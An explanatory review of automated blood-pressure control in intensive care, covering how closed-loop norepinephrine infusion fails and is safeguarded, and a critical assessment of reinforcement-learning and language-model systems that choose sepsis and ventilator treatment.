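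The calculation also assumes that the hours tested resemble those of later use. An expert who corrects a loose connection at once makes a trial safer than an ordinary night shift. A safety count would also need to include cases like the patient whom Merouani and colleagues excluded because of a "technical problem" that they do not describe.

Ordinary use could supply the missing hours much faster than trials. Ten units, each with five patients on controllers, would reach 30,000 hours in 25 days, but the total would be useful only if staff recorded every fault and every time they had to take over.

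## How automatic infusion fails, and the safeguards

A closed-loop controller can mask a faulty blood pressure reading because it changes the dose until the reading is back on target. The display then looks normal, but the patient's real pressure is off by the size of the error. On an ordinary monitor, the wrong number stays on the screen, where a nurse may notice it. Faults in the pump or the connection to it can also leave the patient with too much drug or none.

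### The pressure signal

The transducer of an arterial line has to sit level with the heart, because the weight of the fluid in the line adds to the pressure it measures. Each 10 cm of height difference changes the reading by about 7 mmHg. If staff raise the bed of the man with septic shock by 20 cm and the transducer stays on its pole, the monitor will read about 15 mmHg too high. On a fixed dose, his MAP of 70 would appear as 85, which might make a nurse look for the reason. A controller would lower the norepinephrine until the monitor showed 70 again, leaving his true MAP at 55.

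Checks on the shape of the pressure wave don't catch a transducer at the wrong height, because the wave looks normal. Rinehart and colleagues had the transducer re-levelled during some operations, which works if somebody remembers to do it. Felippe and colleagues suggest adding a second sensor, such as an arm cuff that takes occasional readings, and having a person review the two whenever they differ by more than a set limit. Cuff and arterial line readings rarely agree exactly, so a limit of 5 mmHg would produce many false alarms, but a limit of 15 mmHg would miss a transducer that had slipped by 10 cm.

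Air bubbles and kinks in the arterial line damp the pressure wave, flattening it. The peaks read too low and the troughs too high, but the mean arterial pressure (MAP) changes much less. A controller that aims for a systolic pressure, as Rinehart and colleagues' did, would therefore give too much drug, while one that aims for MAP would be less affected. Staff can test for damping by briefly flushing the line and watching how the wave settles. The test takes a nurse's time, and the controller has to ignore the readings during it.

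Sometimes the signal disappears altogether. In the early trial of on-off control during caesarean sections, according to Felippe and colleagues, monitoring failures interrupted the system in 7 of 60 patients (12%, 95% interval about 6% to 22%), mostly because shivering disturbed the arm cuff. Ngan Kee, Tam and colleagues (2007), in *Closed‐loop feedback computer‐controlled infusion of phenylephrine for maintaining blood pressure*, describe the controller's use in 53 patients, which equals the original 60 minus those 7. The trial's finding that 94.6% of readings were within 20% of baseline therefore probably covers only the women in whom the system kept working. The 12% can't be used to estimate the failure rate in intensive care, where many patients are sedated and have an arterial line, but it shows that a performance figure can omit a sizeable share of patients.

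When readings stop, the simplest software keeps using the last one. Felippe and colleagues accept this for very short gaps and call it hazardous for long ones. The invented patient's MAP is 40 + 100u at a norepinephrine dose of u micrograms per kilogram per minute. At each step, his controller adds 0.005 times the target minus the reading to the dose. If the signal freezes at 66 with a target of 70, the controller adds 0.02 at each step until the fault ends. After ten steps his real MAP is 86, but the software still uses 66. If the signal freezes at exactly 70, the controller leaves the dose unchanged, whatever happens to him.

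Putting a time stamp on every reading lets the software reject values that are too old, which solves most of this. For arm cuffs, Felippe and colleagues recommend alerting a clinician after two missed measurements in a row. A strict age limit causes more interruptions, because every blood sample taken through the arterial line also stops the signal.

Filters for implausible values have a similar drawback. A fall in MAP from 70 to 35 within seconds usually means that someone has touched the line, but it can also mean that the heart has stopped pumping. A filter that discards every such reading would also discard the real emergencies. The software can stop changing the dose when a reading is doubtful, but it should still pass that reading to the monitor's alarms.

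### Lost and late commands

Felippe and colleagues found communication failures between controller and pump in two of the studies they reviewed. The causes included third-party drivers and mismatched protocols. As a result, dose changes arrived late or not at all. They do not report how many patients this affected.

In an ICU, the pressure data may also cross a hospital network before reaching the controller. Messages can get lost or queue up, and device clocks can be out of sync, so readings that appear continuous may be out of date. The extra delay can make a previously stable controller oscillate.

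The usual safeguard is a watchdog, a timer that a regular signal from the other device keeps resetting. If the signal stops, the timer runs out and the device enters its fallback mode. Merouani and colleagues used a similar but simpler safeguard in their septic shock trial, an alarm that sounded if the computer became disconnected. The timer is hard to set. A five-second limit would end automatic control and call a nurse even for brief network interruptions, while a two-minute limit could leave a patient whose pressure was collapsing without a correction for that long before anyone knew.

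A watchdog confirms that the connection works but not that the message was right. Suppose a mismatch in units turns an order for 8 micrograms per minute into 8 millilitres per hour instead of the correct 30. The patient gets about a quarter of the intended dose, even though the connection is working. To catch this, the pump can send back the rate and dose it is running so the software can compare them with the order. Somebody has to decide in advance what happens when the two differ.

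### Empty syringes and blocked lines

Many ICUs give norepinephrine from syringes that run out several times a day. *Automatic versus manual changeovers of norepinephrine infusion pumps in critically ill adults* (Greau, Lascarrou and colleagues, 2015) compared two ways of switching to a new syringe. Each 50 ml syringe held 0.3 milligrams of norepinephrine per kilogram of body weight, so it would last about six hours at 0.8 micrograms per kilogram per minute, the median rate in one group. For 18 patients, nurses started a second pump and turned a tap when the first syringe was nearly empty. For 32 others, a workstation linked two pumps and switched between them.

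MAP fell by at least 20% within 15 minutes in 24 of the 193 manual changes (12.4%) and 12 of the 218 automatic ones (5.5%). After adjustment, the odds of such a fall were about half as high with the workstation (odds ratio 0.47, interval 0.22 to 0.98). Falls below 50 mmHg were about equally common, at 4.7% and 4.1%. The evidence is weaker than that of a randomised trial because the researchers put every patient after the first 36 in the automatic group to reach the planned number of changes.

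The workstation kept the flow steady and did not adjust the dose to the patient's blood pressure. With a closed-loop controller, a gap in the flow would lower the pressure, the controller would raise the rate, and the new syringe would start at a dose the patient didn't need. The software could ignore the pressure for a few minutes around each syringe change, but then it would also ignore a fall with another cause.

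Longer use makes interruptions to the pressure data and the infusion unavoidable. *Closed-loop regulation of arterial pressure after acute brain death* reports a 24-hour experiment in which a pig received nitroglycerine, a drug that lowers blood pressure. The pressure data stopped while someone replaced the transducer, and the infusion paused while someone changed the syringe. A two-hour trial may not include either of these routine jobs.

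Blocked tubing takes longer to trigger an alarm at low flow rates, because the pump detects a blockage from the pressure that builds up in the line. With Greau and colleagues' syringes, a dose of 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute is 3 ml per hour. If the line and syringe can take up 0.5 ml before the pressure sets off the alarm, the alarm would come after ten minutes at that dose and after an hour at 0.05. Norepinephrine wears off within a couple of minutes, so the patient's blood pressure would fall long before the alarm sounded, and the controller would respond by raising the rate setting on a pump that could deliver nothing. If the blockage then cleared suddenly, the patient would receive the trapped 0.5 ml at once, which is ten minutes' worth of drug at the higher dose. A more sensitive alarm would sound earlier, but it would also give false alarms whenever the patient bent an arm.

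A newly started pump can have the opposite problem, delivering no drug until its mechanism has taken up the slack. Nurses in Greau and colleagues' study shortened this delay by running the new pump until a drop appeared at the end of the tubing. In case a pump failed completely, Rinehart and colleagues had a second norepinephrine pump connected and set to zero, but they never needed it in 12 operations. A spare pump for every patient costs money, takes up space, and gives staff another line to confuse with the first.

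### Recalls and tampering

Some pumps also have faults when they leave the factory. Between 2005 and 2009, US regulators received about 56,000 reports of adverse events linked to infusion pumps of all kinds, and manufacturers issued 87 recalls. Nearly all of those pumps were under manual control. FDA guidance asks anyone building a closed-loop device from existing products to look up recalls and incident reports for each component, and to watch for later changes by its manufacturer.

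An automatic controller may need better components than a nurse does. A pump that delivers the right volume over an hour might do so in uneven pulses, which makes little difference if a nurse changes the rate twice a shift. But Rinehart and colleagues' controller changed the rate about every 12 seconds. The FDA therefore wants evidence that the pump is accurate over periods no longer than a controller's update interval, a test that few general-purpose pumps were designed to pass.

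An intruder could in principle control a pump that accepts commands from software. In 2015, US regulators urged hospitals to stop using the Symbiq, a networked pump made by Hospira, because someone with access to the hospital network could have changed the dose. They knew of no case in which this had happened. Closed-loop control adds another risk, since a false pressure reading would change the dose just as a false command to the pump would. Checking the identity of every device protects against both, and a dose ceiling stored in the pump limits the damage if that check fails. However, the identity check can delay treatment in an emergency, when a nurse needs a replacement pump to work immediately and it will not accept commands until someone has registered it.

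### A normal pressure in a bleeding patient

The most dangerous failure can happen when every part is working. Suppose a 70 kg patient is bleeding slowly into his abdomen after an operation, while a controller holds his MAP at 70 mmHg. He starts on 0.05 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute. As with the invented patient, each increase of 0.01 in that rate raises his MAP by 1 mmHg. The bleeding lowers the MAP he would have without the drug by 1 mmHg every four minutes.

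| Minutes | MAP without the drug | Controller's dose | MAP with the controller | MAP if the dose had stayed at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65 | 0.05 | 70 | 70 |
| 20 | 60 | 0.10 | 70 | 65 |
| 40 | 55 | 0.15 | 70 | 60 |
| 60 | 50 | 0.20 | 70 | 55 |
| 80 | 45 | 0.25 | 70 | 50 |
| 100 | 40 | 0.30 | 70 | 45 |

A monitor with its lower limit at 65 would sound an alarm just after 20 minutes if the dose were fixed, but with the controller it stays silent for all 100 minutes. By then the patient is on six times the original dose and would have a MAP of 40 without it. His pressure is normal because his vessels are tightly narrowed around a shrinking volume of blood, so his organs may be getting far too little. Real patients would decline less regularly, and the drug would probably lose some of its effect as the bleeding continued.

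The FDA describes this hazard in its guidance. A device that stabilises a measurement also suppresses the alarm tied to it, so the patient can get worse unnoticed. Automatic control removes another clue. A nurse who kept this patient's MAP at 70 by hand would have had to raise the rate repeatedly, and would probably have begun to ask why.

The better a controller maintains blood pressure, the longer it hides bleeding. Sriram and colleagues treated a pig that had probably lost blood, and its pressure was off target for much of the time, so a pressure alarm could still have warned someone. Bleeding fails to set off such an alarm only when the patient responds well enough to norepinephrine for the controller to keep the pressure on target.

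The usual dose limits give little protection. In Bogotá, the ICUs' hard limit for norepinephrine was 0.8 micrograms per kilogram per minute, which this patient never approaches. A controller with a ceiling of 15 micrograms per minute, or 0.21 per kilogram, would alert the nurse after about 66 minutes, three-quarters of an hour later than the plain monitor on a fixed dose. His MAP would then start to fall and would drop below 65 about 20 minutes later. The FDA also recommends an alert when a device has been at its maximum for some time without reaching the target. A device that relied only on that alert would warn the nurse even later.

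A ceiling of 0.10 would catch this bleed early, but it would make the controller useless for many patients with septic shock. The patients in Merouani and colleagues' trial, for example, were on six to eight times that dose.

Limits on how fast the dose can change don't help either, because the dose rises in small steps. Merouani and colleagues' approval rule for large changes applied only at infusion rates above 1 milligram per hour, which is about 0.24 micrograms per kilogram per minute for a 70 kg patient. Starting from that rate, a controller that acts every seven minutes needs to raise the dose by only about 7% each time to keep up with this bleed, which is too little to trigger the rule.

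The alarm therefore has to come from the dose and its trend. Several rules are possible, and they differ in how soon they would sound for this patient:

- When the dose reaches 0.20: after 60 minutes.
- When it has risen by 0.10 within an hour: after 40 minutes.
- When it has doubled within an hour: after 20 minutes, about as early as the pressure alarm would have come on a fixed dose.

The doubling rule looks best here but works badly for other patients. A rise from 0.01 to 0.02 would set off the alarm needlessly, while a patient on 0.60 would have to reach 1.20 before it sounded. Using a fixed rise in dose is also flawed, because patients vary in their sensitivity to the drug. An increase of 0.05 conceals a fall of 5 mmHg in this patient but only 2.5 mmHg in one who responds half as strongly. Software that estimates each patient's response could calculate the fall in pressure that the rise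 in dose is concealing, and sound the alarm at 5 mmHg for everyone. But the estimate would be wrong if the patient's response weakened during a bleed.

Every version of the dose alarm will also sound when nobody is bleeding, because deeper sedation, a worsening infection or a higher target set by the doctor would also raise the dose. If a unit has five patients on controllers, each sets off the alarm twice a day, and one patient a month has a hidden bleed, staff will get about 300 alarms for every bleed. These alarms are less wasteful than 300 false arrhythmia alarms, since a patient with a worsening infection also needs a visit. An alarm caused by a higher target doesn't require a visit, and the software can suppress it because it records target changes.

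A second measurement can help to separate the causes. In *Closed-loop automated critical care as proof-of-concept study for resuscitation*, Patel, Goenaga-Diaz and colleagues (2022) tested a system on pigs in shock that also measured central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, which tends to fall when blood volume is low. The system usually did nothing when MAP was normal (between 60 and 70). But it intervened even then if the pig was on more than 0.5 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute and its central venous pressure was below 6 mmHg.

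The rule correctly looks for a good pressure combined with a suspiciously high drug dose. But its threshold would have missed the bleeding patient, whose dose reaches only 0.30. Patel and colleagues designed their rules around one specific injury and reported on five pigs, with no comparison group. They did not test how the system handles unstable pressure signals or whether the rule detects a new bleed. Their system could also give salt solution automatically, which can hide bleeding because the fluid raises the pressure but carries almost no oxygen. In a level-four controller, the same rule could call someone to the bed.

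Once the alarm sounds, the controller can keep raising the dose or hold it until a clinician has looked for the cause. Holding the dose forces a clinician to make a decision and allows a fall in blood pressure to trigger the pressure alarm again. But it also lets the pressure fall in a patient whose infection has worsened and who needs more drug right away. Raising the dose while repeating the alarm helps maintain that patient's blood pressure, but makes it easier for a busy nurse to put off responding.

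### What the pump should do after a fault

When a fault stops a controller, many minutes can pass before a person takes over. Until then, the pump can hold the last rate, stop the drug, or switch to a rate that staff chose beforehand. None of these options is always safe, as three example patients show. Each has a MAP of 70 when the pressure signal fails, gains 1 mmHg from every 0.01 of norepinephrine, and has a preset rate of 0.10.

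| Patient | Hold the last rate | Stop the drug | Use the preset rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable on 0.30 | 70 | 40 | 50 |
| On 0.30 under deep sedation, which then wears off and raises his pressure by 30 | 100 | 70 | 80 |
| On 0.05, and then an infection lowers his pressure by 15 | 55 | 50 | 60 |

Each option comes closest to a MAP of 70 in one patient and does worse in the others. For a patient who depends on norepinephrine, stopping the infusion is the quickest way to a collapse, even though it looks cautious because most machines stop when they break. A MAP of 100 can be as harmful in someone with a swollen brain or fresh stitches in an artery. The FDA accepts that safe responses differ by patient group, place of use and way of working, and gives the preset rate as one example of a fallback for a disconnected sensor.

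Holding the last rate is probably the best default for a patient who has been stable, but that rate may have been meant to be temporary. If the signal freezes while the controller is correcting a brief dip, the pump will continue at a dose meant to last a minute. Using the average rate over the ten minutes before the fault would be safer, although that average would also be wrong if the transducer had slipped an hour earlier.

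The right fallback also depends on what broke. If the connection is lost, the controller can't send instructions, so the pump must already have its own. If the pump is blocked, no infusion rate will help, and the patient needs the spare pump. Staff could choose a fallback for each patient at the start of treatment and review it every shift, but they could forget to update it. Even the best of the three options leaves the third patient at 60, so every fallback has to include an alarm.

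The nurse who answers the alarm needs to know why automatic control stopped, how much drug the patient has received and how the patient's blood pressure has changed. The FDA wants the device to show all of this. Its guidance also says that before returning to automatic control, staff should enter any treatment they gave manually, because the controller would otherwise calculate its limits without accounting for it.

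### More alarms, and few reported faults

Nearly all these safeguards rely on alerting staff. The workstation in Greau and colleagues' study sounded a buzzer at every automatic syringe change so that a nurse would watch the blood pressure. The pressure fell by at least 20% after 12 of the 218 changes, so by that measure about one buzzer in 18 signaled a problem. Nurses have good reason to discount such an alarm. If a controller also sounds alarms for a doubtful signal, a disagreement between sensors, a lost connection and a rising dose, responding to them all could take up much of the time that it saves nurses on adjusting the pump.

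Automatic infusion should also prevent many ordinary pressure alarms, since it keeps MAP within limits for longer. Whether the total number of alarms goes up or down is unknown. Alvarado-Sánchez and colleagues did not compare numbers of alarms in their meta-analysis, and they did not collect results on device faults or staff overrides.

Reporting of faults and interventions is uneven across the trials. Rinehart and colleagues report no technical errors, stoppages or overrides in their 12 patients. At a median of four hours each, they observed about 48 hours of use, so by the rule of three their result is compatible with faults as frequent as one every 16 hours. Merouani and colleagues let doctors interrupt the controller at any time and had a study manager on call day and night, but they do not report how often anyone interrupted it or called. Patel and colleagues excluded one of their eight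 pigs because of an error with the pump rates, which they do not explain further.

Felippe and colleagues conclude that researchers report faults far less fully than blood pressure results. They propose reporting the type and duration of each failure in every trial, how staff discovered it and how long recovery took, along with the number of overrides and the reasons for them.

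## AI systems that choose the treatment

A closed-loop controller works with a target and drug chosen by a person, whereas a level-five system chooses both itself. For the man with septic shock, a level-five system might decide to give fluid, add a second vasopressor such as vasopressin, or lower the pressure target.

Doctors disagree about how to choose treatment for sepsis. *Artificial intelligence in health care* (2020) describes the traditional sequence: aim for a MAP above 65, give fluid until it stops helping, then start a vasopressor if the patient is still in shock. It adds that one pressure target probably doesn't suit everyone and that the balance between fluid and vasopressors is still in dispute. A large trial summarised on the McMaster Optimal Aging Portal compared early vasopressors and restricted fluid with more fluid and later vasopressors, and found no difference in deaths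 at 90 days. If the two strategies do equally well on average, software would have to improve on them by identifying which patients need which strategy. Researchers have tried to learn this from the records of past patients.

### Learning a policy from old records

Their usual method is reinforcement learning, in which software learns which decisions lead to the highest total reward over time. The best-known early example in intensive care is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues at Imperial College London published in 2018. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes how they built it from the records of 17,083 patients with sepsis in Boston. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) describes the AI Clinician's actions and rewards.

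- The state is the patient's condition. The software split each stay into four-hour blocks and assigned every block to one of 750 groups of similar patients.
- The action is the treatment for that block, one of 25 combinations of fluid dose and vasopressor dose.
- The reward is positive if the patient is alive 90 days after admission to intensive care and negative if the patient has died.
- The policy is the rule that assigns an action to each state.

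The reward comes months after most of the decisions, so the software has to work out how much each one contributed. In Q-learning, the method that Festor and colleagues used for a later version, it keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. It goes through the recorded decisions and adjusts the estimate after each one:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

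Here r is any immediate reward, s′ is the patient's next state, and max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action in that state. The learning rate, α, sets the size of the adjustment. The discount factor, γ, makes later rewards count slightly less. Suppose the current estimate for a dose is 40, there is no immediate reward, and the patient moves to a state whose best action is worth 70. With γ at 0.99 and α at 0.1, the estimate rises to 40 + 0.1 × (69.3 − 40), or about 42.9. After many passes through the records, the reward for survival has raised the estimates for the earlier decisions that tended to precede it. The policy then chooses the action with the highest Q in each state.

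Choosing the dose with the highest estimated survival favours doses that looked good by luck. If 1,000 patients in one clinical state received the usual dose and 70% survived, the estimate for that dose is reliable. If three received an unusual dose that is no better, there is a 34% chance that all three survived (0.7³), and the software would then rank the unusual dose first. Designers can exclude rarely used doses, but then the software can't recommend doses that doctors seldom use.

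### How a helpful drug can look harmful

More records would solve the problem of luck but not that of confounding, which occurs when something that influenced the doctor's decision also influenced the outcome. In an imaginary group of 1,000 patients, half are very ill. A high vasopressor dose cuts the death rate by a fifth in both halves, and doctors mostly give it to the very ill.

| Patients | Dose | Number | Deaths | Death rate |
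|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less ill | Low | 400 | 40 | 10% |
| Less ill | High | 100 | 8 | 8% |
| Very ill | Low | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Very ill | High | 400 | 160 | 40% |
| Everyone | Low | 500 | 90 | 18% |
| Everyone | High | 500 | 168 | 33.6% |

Software that could distinguish the two groups would correctly choose the high dose for both. If the records don't include the severity of illness, the software has only the last two rows, in which the death rate is nearly twice as high with the high dose. It would learn to give everyone the low dose and would predict 180 deaths per 1,000 patients, compared with 258 under the doctors' care. That policy would actually result in 300 deaths, while giving everyone the high dose would result in 240.

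Real records include measures of severity such as blood pressure, lactate and organ failure scores, so the error would usually be smaller than this. But they omit some of what doctors act on. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* gives the example of fluid loss that no one can measure. Software working from an incomplete fluid record might recommend more fluid when a clinician can see that the patient already has too much.

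The bias can also make treatment look better than it is. Festor and colleagues tried to exclude patients whose doctors had limited or withdrawn treatment, but concede that some dying patients whose low blood pressure was deliberately left untreated will have remained in the data. Those patients received little vasopressor and died, which would make higher doses appear to improve survival.

### Estimating the results of a policy nobody followed

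Researchers would like to know how a learned policy performs before they use it on patients. Off-policy evaluation estimates this from the old records, by giving more weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy recommends. In weighted importance sampling, a common version, patient i has the weight

wᵢ = product over all decisions of [π(a | s) / b(a | s)]

where π is the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded action and b is the probability that the doctors would. The estimated value of the policy is Σ wᵢRᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with Rᵢ the patient's total reward. If the policy always picks a single action, one disagreement makes a patient's weight zero.

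Few patients receive treatment that matches the policy at every decision. Two days of treatment involve twelve decisions, one every four hours. If doctors choose the policy's dose half the time, the chance that they do so at all twelve is 0.5¹², or one in 4,096. Out of 10,000 patients, only two or three would count, each representing thousands of others. With two matching patients, the estimated survival rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. If doctors agree with the policy 80% of the time, about 690 of the 10,000 patients match, and the estimate is much more stable. Off-policy evaluation therefore works best for policies that closely resemble existing practice, which have the least potential to improve care.

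The evaluation is also biased by the same confounding. In the imaginary example, it would be based on the 500 patients who received the low dose, 18% of whom died, so its result would match the software's prediction. Including ten times as many patients would make the estimate more stable but would not remove the bias.

### When to start vasopressin

The most prominent later study focused on a narrower decision, when to start vasopressin. Guidelines suggest adding it when norepinephrine alone doesn't maintain blood pressure. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* gives the threshold as a norepinephrine dose of about 0.25 to 0.50 micrograms per kilogram per minute, but no trial has established the best moment. For *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), published in *JAMA*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained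 a model on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals. Each hour, the model could choose whether to start vasopressin. With two possible actions instead of 25, its choices match doctors' choices more often, which makes it easier to evaluate.

Kalimouttou and colleagues then applied the rule to the records of 10,217 patients at 227 other US hospitals.

| | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
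| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (micrograms per kg per minute) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median time since shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |

When doctors' actions matched the rule, the adjusted odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91). The odds of starting dialysis or a similar treatment were about half as high, and the odds of needing a ventilator were the same.

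The rule also scored higher than the doctors in off-policy evaluation, by 31 reward points overall (interval 15 to 52). But among the 628 Californian patients set aside for testing, the advantage was 15 points with an interval from −48 to 129, so the rule could have been much worse or much better than the doctors in that group. Of the 2,362 patients for whom both the doctors and the rule chose vasopressin, only 338 (14%) received it in the hour that the rule recommended.

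To test how well the result stood up to confounding, Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated an E-value of 1.46. This means that an unrecorded factor could explain the whole association if it raised both the likelihood of following the rule and the risk of the outcome by about 46%. In septic shock, an unrecorded factor could plausibly be that strong. In *ABC'S of AI*, a critique that uses OVISS as its example, Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) point out that the model had no data on antibiotics or on whether doctors had brought the source of the infection under control. A team that treats the infection promptly may also start vasopressin promptly, and its patients would do better even if vasopressin made no difference.

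Another check found, as expected, no link between following the rule and whether patients died in odd-numbered or even-numbered time blocks. This is reassuring about errors in the analysis but not about differences in how ill the patients were, because very ill patients are no more likely to die in an odd-numbered block. A more relevant check added characteristics of the hospital and ICU to the analysis. For the 18 Pittsburgh hospitals, this gave an odds ratio of 0.87, with an interval (0.75 to 1.01) that just includes no effect.

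The association with mortality also depended on design choices. It was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour instead of one-hour blocks, weighted the parts of the reward equally, or lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95. If a drug saves lives, that benefit should not depend on the length of the blocks, although a coarser model could miss a real effect of timing.

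Murray and colleagues are particularly concerned about the reward. A death subtracted 20 points and a reduction in the norepinephrine dose added one. The patient's blood pressure, lactate and organ failure score also counted. Vasopressin raises blood pressure, so staff can lower the norepinephrine soon after starting it whether or not the patient is recovering. Without discounting, twenty such reductions would offset a death. With a discount factor of 0.99, a death at hour 100 subtracts only about 7 points from the total calculated at the first hour, so eight early reductions could outweigh it. The French septic shock trial of Merouani and colleagues had the same problem, because the controller's own dose defined when shock was over.

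The model also based each decision on 14 current measurements, without the patient's recent history. Two patients can have the same MAP of 65 and the same norepinephrine dose while one is recovering and the other has been getting worse for six hours. Murray and colleagues call this problem "state aliasing" and recommend adding trends and earlier treatment to the model's inputs.

It is unclear whether the learning added anything. Kalimouttou and colleagues compared their rule with three simple ones, such as starting vasopressin when norepinephrine exceeds 0.7, and all three did worse than the doctors. But Murray and colleagues note that waiting until 0.7 is later than guidelines suggest, and propose 0.25 as a fairer comparison. The learned rule gives vasopressin to 87% of patients, which is close to giving it to nearly everyone early, and a hospital could do that without AI. Natalie Achamallah,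 a critical care physician quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, also says that OVISS doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

Other observational studies can't settle whether starting vasopressin earlier reduces deaths. *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* (Rimawi, 2025) reports that patients who started vasopressin at higher norepinephrine doses or lactate levels died more often, and concludes that how sick they were at that point mattered more than the timing. *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026) covers 155 patients in a hospital whose protocol was to start vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.25 µg/kg/min. Of the patients whose treatment followed the protocol, 30.6% died, compared with 52.6% of the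 others.

That is weak evidence against starting earlier, because the study's percentages imply that only 19 of the 57 patients treated outside the protocol started early. The other 38 did not get vasopressin although their norepinephrine dose had reached 0.25, and many of them would also count as undertreated by OVISS's standard. But atrial fibrillation was more common among the early starters (9 of 19, against 5 of 38), and the OVISS reward did not include this possible harm.

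### Testing the timing in patients

Randomisation removes the confounding, because the allocation doesn't depend on how ill a patient is. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. Each hospital switched every month between starting vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.1 and starting it at 0.4, or at the equivalent dose of another vasopressor. Nurses started vasopressin when the dose reached the threshold in the order, and doctors could depart from the strategy for individual patients. Enrolment began in February 2024 and was due to end in July 2025.

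The trial had an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths at 28 days from 33.0% to 27.6%, which is a large effect for a change in timing. Murray and colleagues cite pooled trials of vasopressin and similar drugs in which the relative risk of death was 0.95 (interval 0.87 to 1.04). This trial could therefore miss a modest benefit.

A result in favour of the lower threshold would support the general direction of the OVISS rule, but testing the AI would require a trial comparing patients treated by the learned rule with patients treated by a sensible fixed threshold. Kalimouttou and colleagues did not test their rule prospectively and call for randomised trials before bedside use. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that the team planned to introduce the rule in real clinical settings. For fluids, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1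 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, describes most of the evidence for AI guidance as retrospective and says unsupervised use needs stronger evidence.

### Four hazards for the AI Clinician

A policy that is promising on average can still recommend something dangerous for a particular patient. Festor and colleagues worked with clinical experts to define four such hazards, covering too little and too much of both fluid and vasopressor, and searched for them in 984,269 decision points from the Boston records. The definitions of two hazards use central venous pressure (CVP) as a rough guide to blood volume.

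| Situation (number of decision points) | Hazardous decision | How often clinicians made it |
|---|---|---|
| MAP below 55 (29,089) | No vasopressor, and at most 20 ml of fluid per hour | 54% |
| MAP above 95 (118,869) | The highest vasopressor dose, over 0.65 micrograms per kg per minute | 2.5% |
| MAP of 55 or less and CVP of 5 or less (661) | No fluid | 54% |
| MAP of 75 or more, CVP of 15 or more, and over 10 litres of fluid accumulated (9,409) | The highest fluid dose, over 240 ml per hour | 37% |

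Clinicians made one of these decisions at 21,489 points, or 2.2% of the total. The original AI Clinician would have done so at 20,079 points (2.0%). It did better than clinicians on three of the hazards. The difference on the third hazard in the table could be due to chance.

Festor and colleagues then retrained the software with a penalty of 30 points for every hazardous decision, a value they chose by trial and error. The new version recommended low vasopressor doses more often, probably because this left fewer patients with untreated low blood pressure. Its hazardous recommendations fell to 18,929 (1.9%), which was 12% fewer than the clinicians made but only about one fewer per 1,000 decisions than before the retraining.

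Surprisingly many hazardous decisions remained. A penalty discourages a decision but doesn't forbid it, so the software will still choose it where the expected reward is high enough. Grouping patients into states may also contribute. Patients with MAPs of 53 and 60 in the same group get the same recommendation, but it counts as a hazard only for the patient at 53.

The comparison with clinicians is weaker than it appears. Some of the clinicians' "hazardous" decisions at low pressure may have been sensible restraint, since they were more common in patients with low lactate, less organ failure and no sedation. Some patients with a brain haemorrhage need a MAP above 95. Festor and colleagues did not check whether patients came to harm after the decisions labelled hazardous. They also compared recommendations for states that patients had reached under the clinicians' treatment. Under the AI Clinician's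 treatment, patients would have reached different states and might have had fewer or more dangerous pressures.

Off-policy evaluation gave the retrained policy a value of 90, against 99.5 for the original and 0 for the clinicians. Part of the drop is automatic, because the new reward includes penalties. The gap between the software and the clinicians is so wide that it reflects the evaluation method more than the treatment. The hazards are more useful than these values, because a doctor can read each one and disagree with it. They could form part of a safety case, and Festor and colleagues likewise present the work as necessary but not sufficient for clinical use.

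### A language model at the ventilator

Researchers can avoid biased records by testing software on simulated patients. In *VentAgent*, Hao, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested a language-model agent this way. The agent sets the ventilator for patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), in which inflamed lungs stiffen and fill with fluid. High ventilator pressures help oxygen enter the blood but can injure the lungs, while gentler settings let carbon dioxide build up, which makes the blood acidic.

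VentAgent adjusts six ventilator settings every 30 minutes, including the oxygen concentration, the breathing rate and the size of each breath. One sub-agent summarises the patient's condition and the limits that apply, and another chooses an overall strategy. An oxygen specialist and a ventilation specialist each propose a conservative, a standard and an aggressive option, giving nine combinations. Three reviewers criticise these combinations on lung protection, oxygen supply and blood acidity, and a coordinator decides. An audit agent checks each stage and can send work back, and a memory agent records what worked.

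Hao and colleagues tested VentAgent on 100 virtual patients in a physiology simulator for 24 simulated hours each. In severe ARDS, the rate of dangerously acidic blood (pH below 7.15) was 8.0% with VentAgent, 28.1% with the same language model, GPT-4o mini, prompted to reason step by step, and 36.6% with that model given only a few examples. The rate of breaths over the size limit was 1.2% with VentAgent and 18.9% with the examples alone. Removing the lung-protection reviewer improved oxygen scores in moderate and severe cases but sharply worsened the lung scores, so that reviewer did restrain the others.

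Organising the model's work clearly helps, but the main results compare VentAgent only with other ways of using the same language model. A comparison with a doctor following a standard lung-protection protocol would be more informative. VentAgent also had an advantage in the scoring, because its reviewers checked for much the same goals that the score rewarded. Testing in a simulator avoids the biases of hospital records but relies on the designers' assumptions, which may not account for real patients coughing, bleeding and developing new infections, or for their sensors coming loose.

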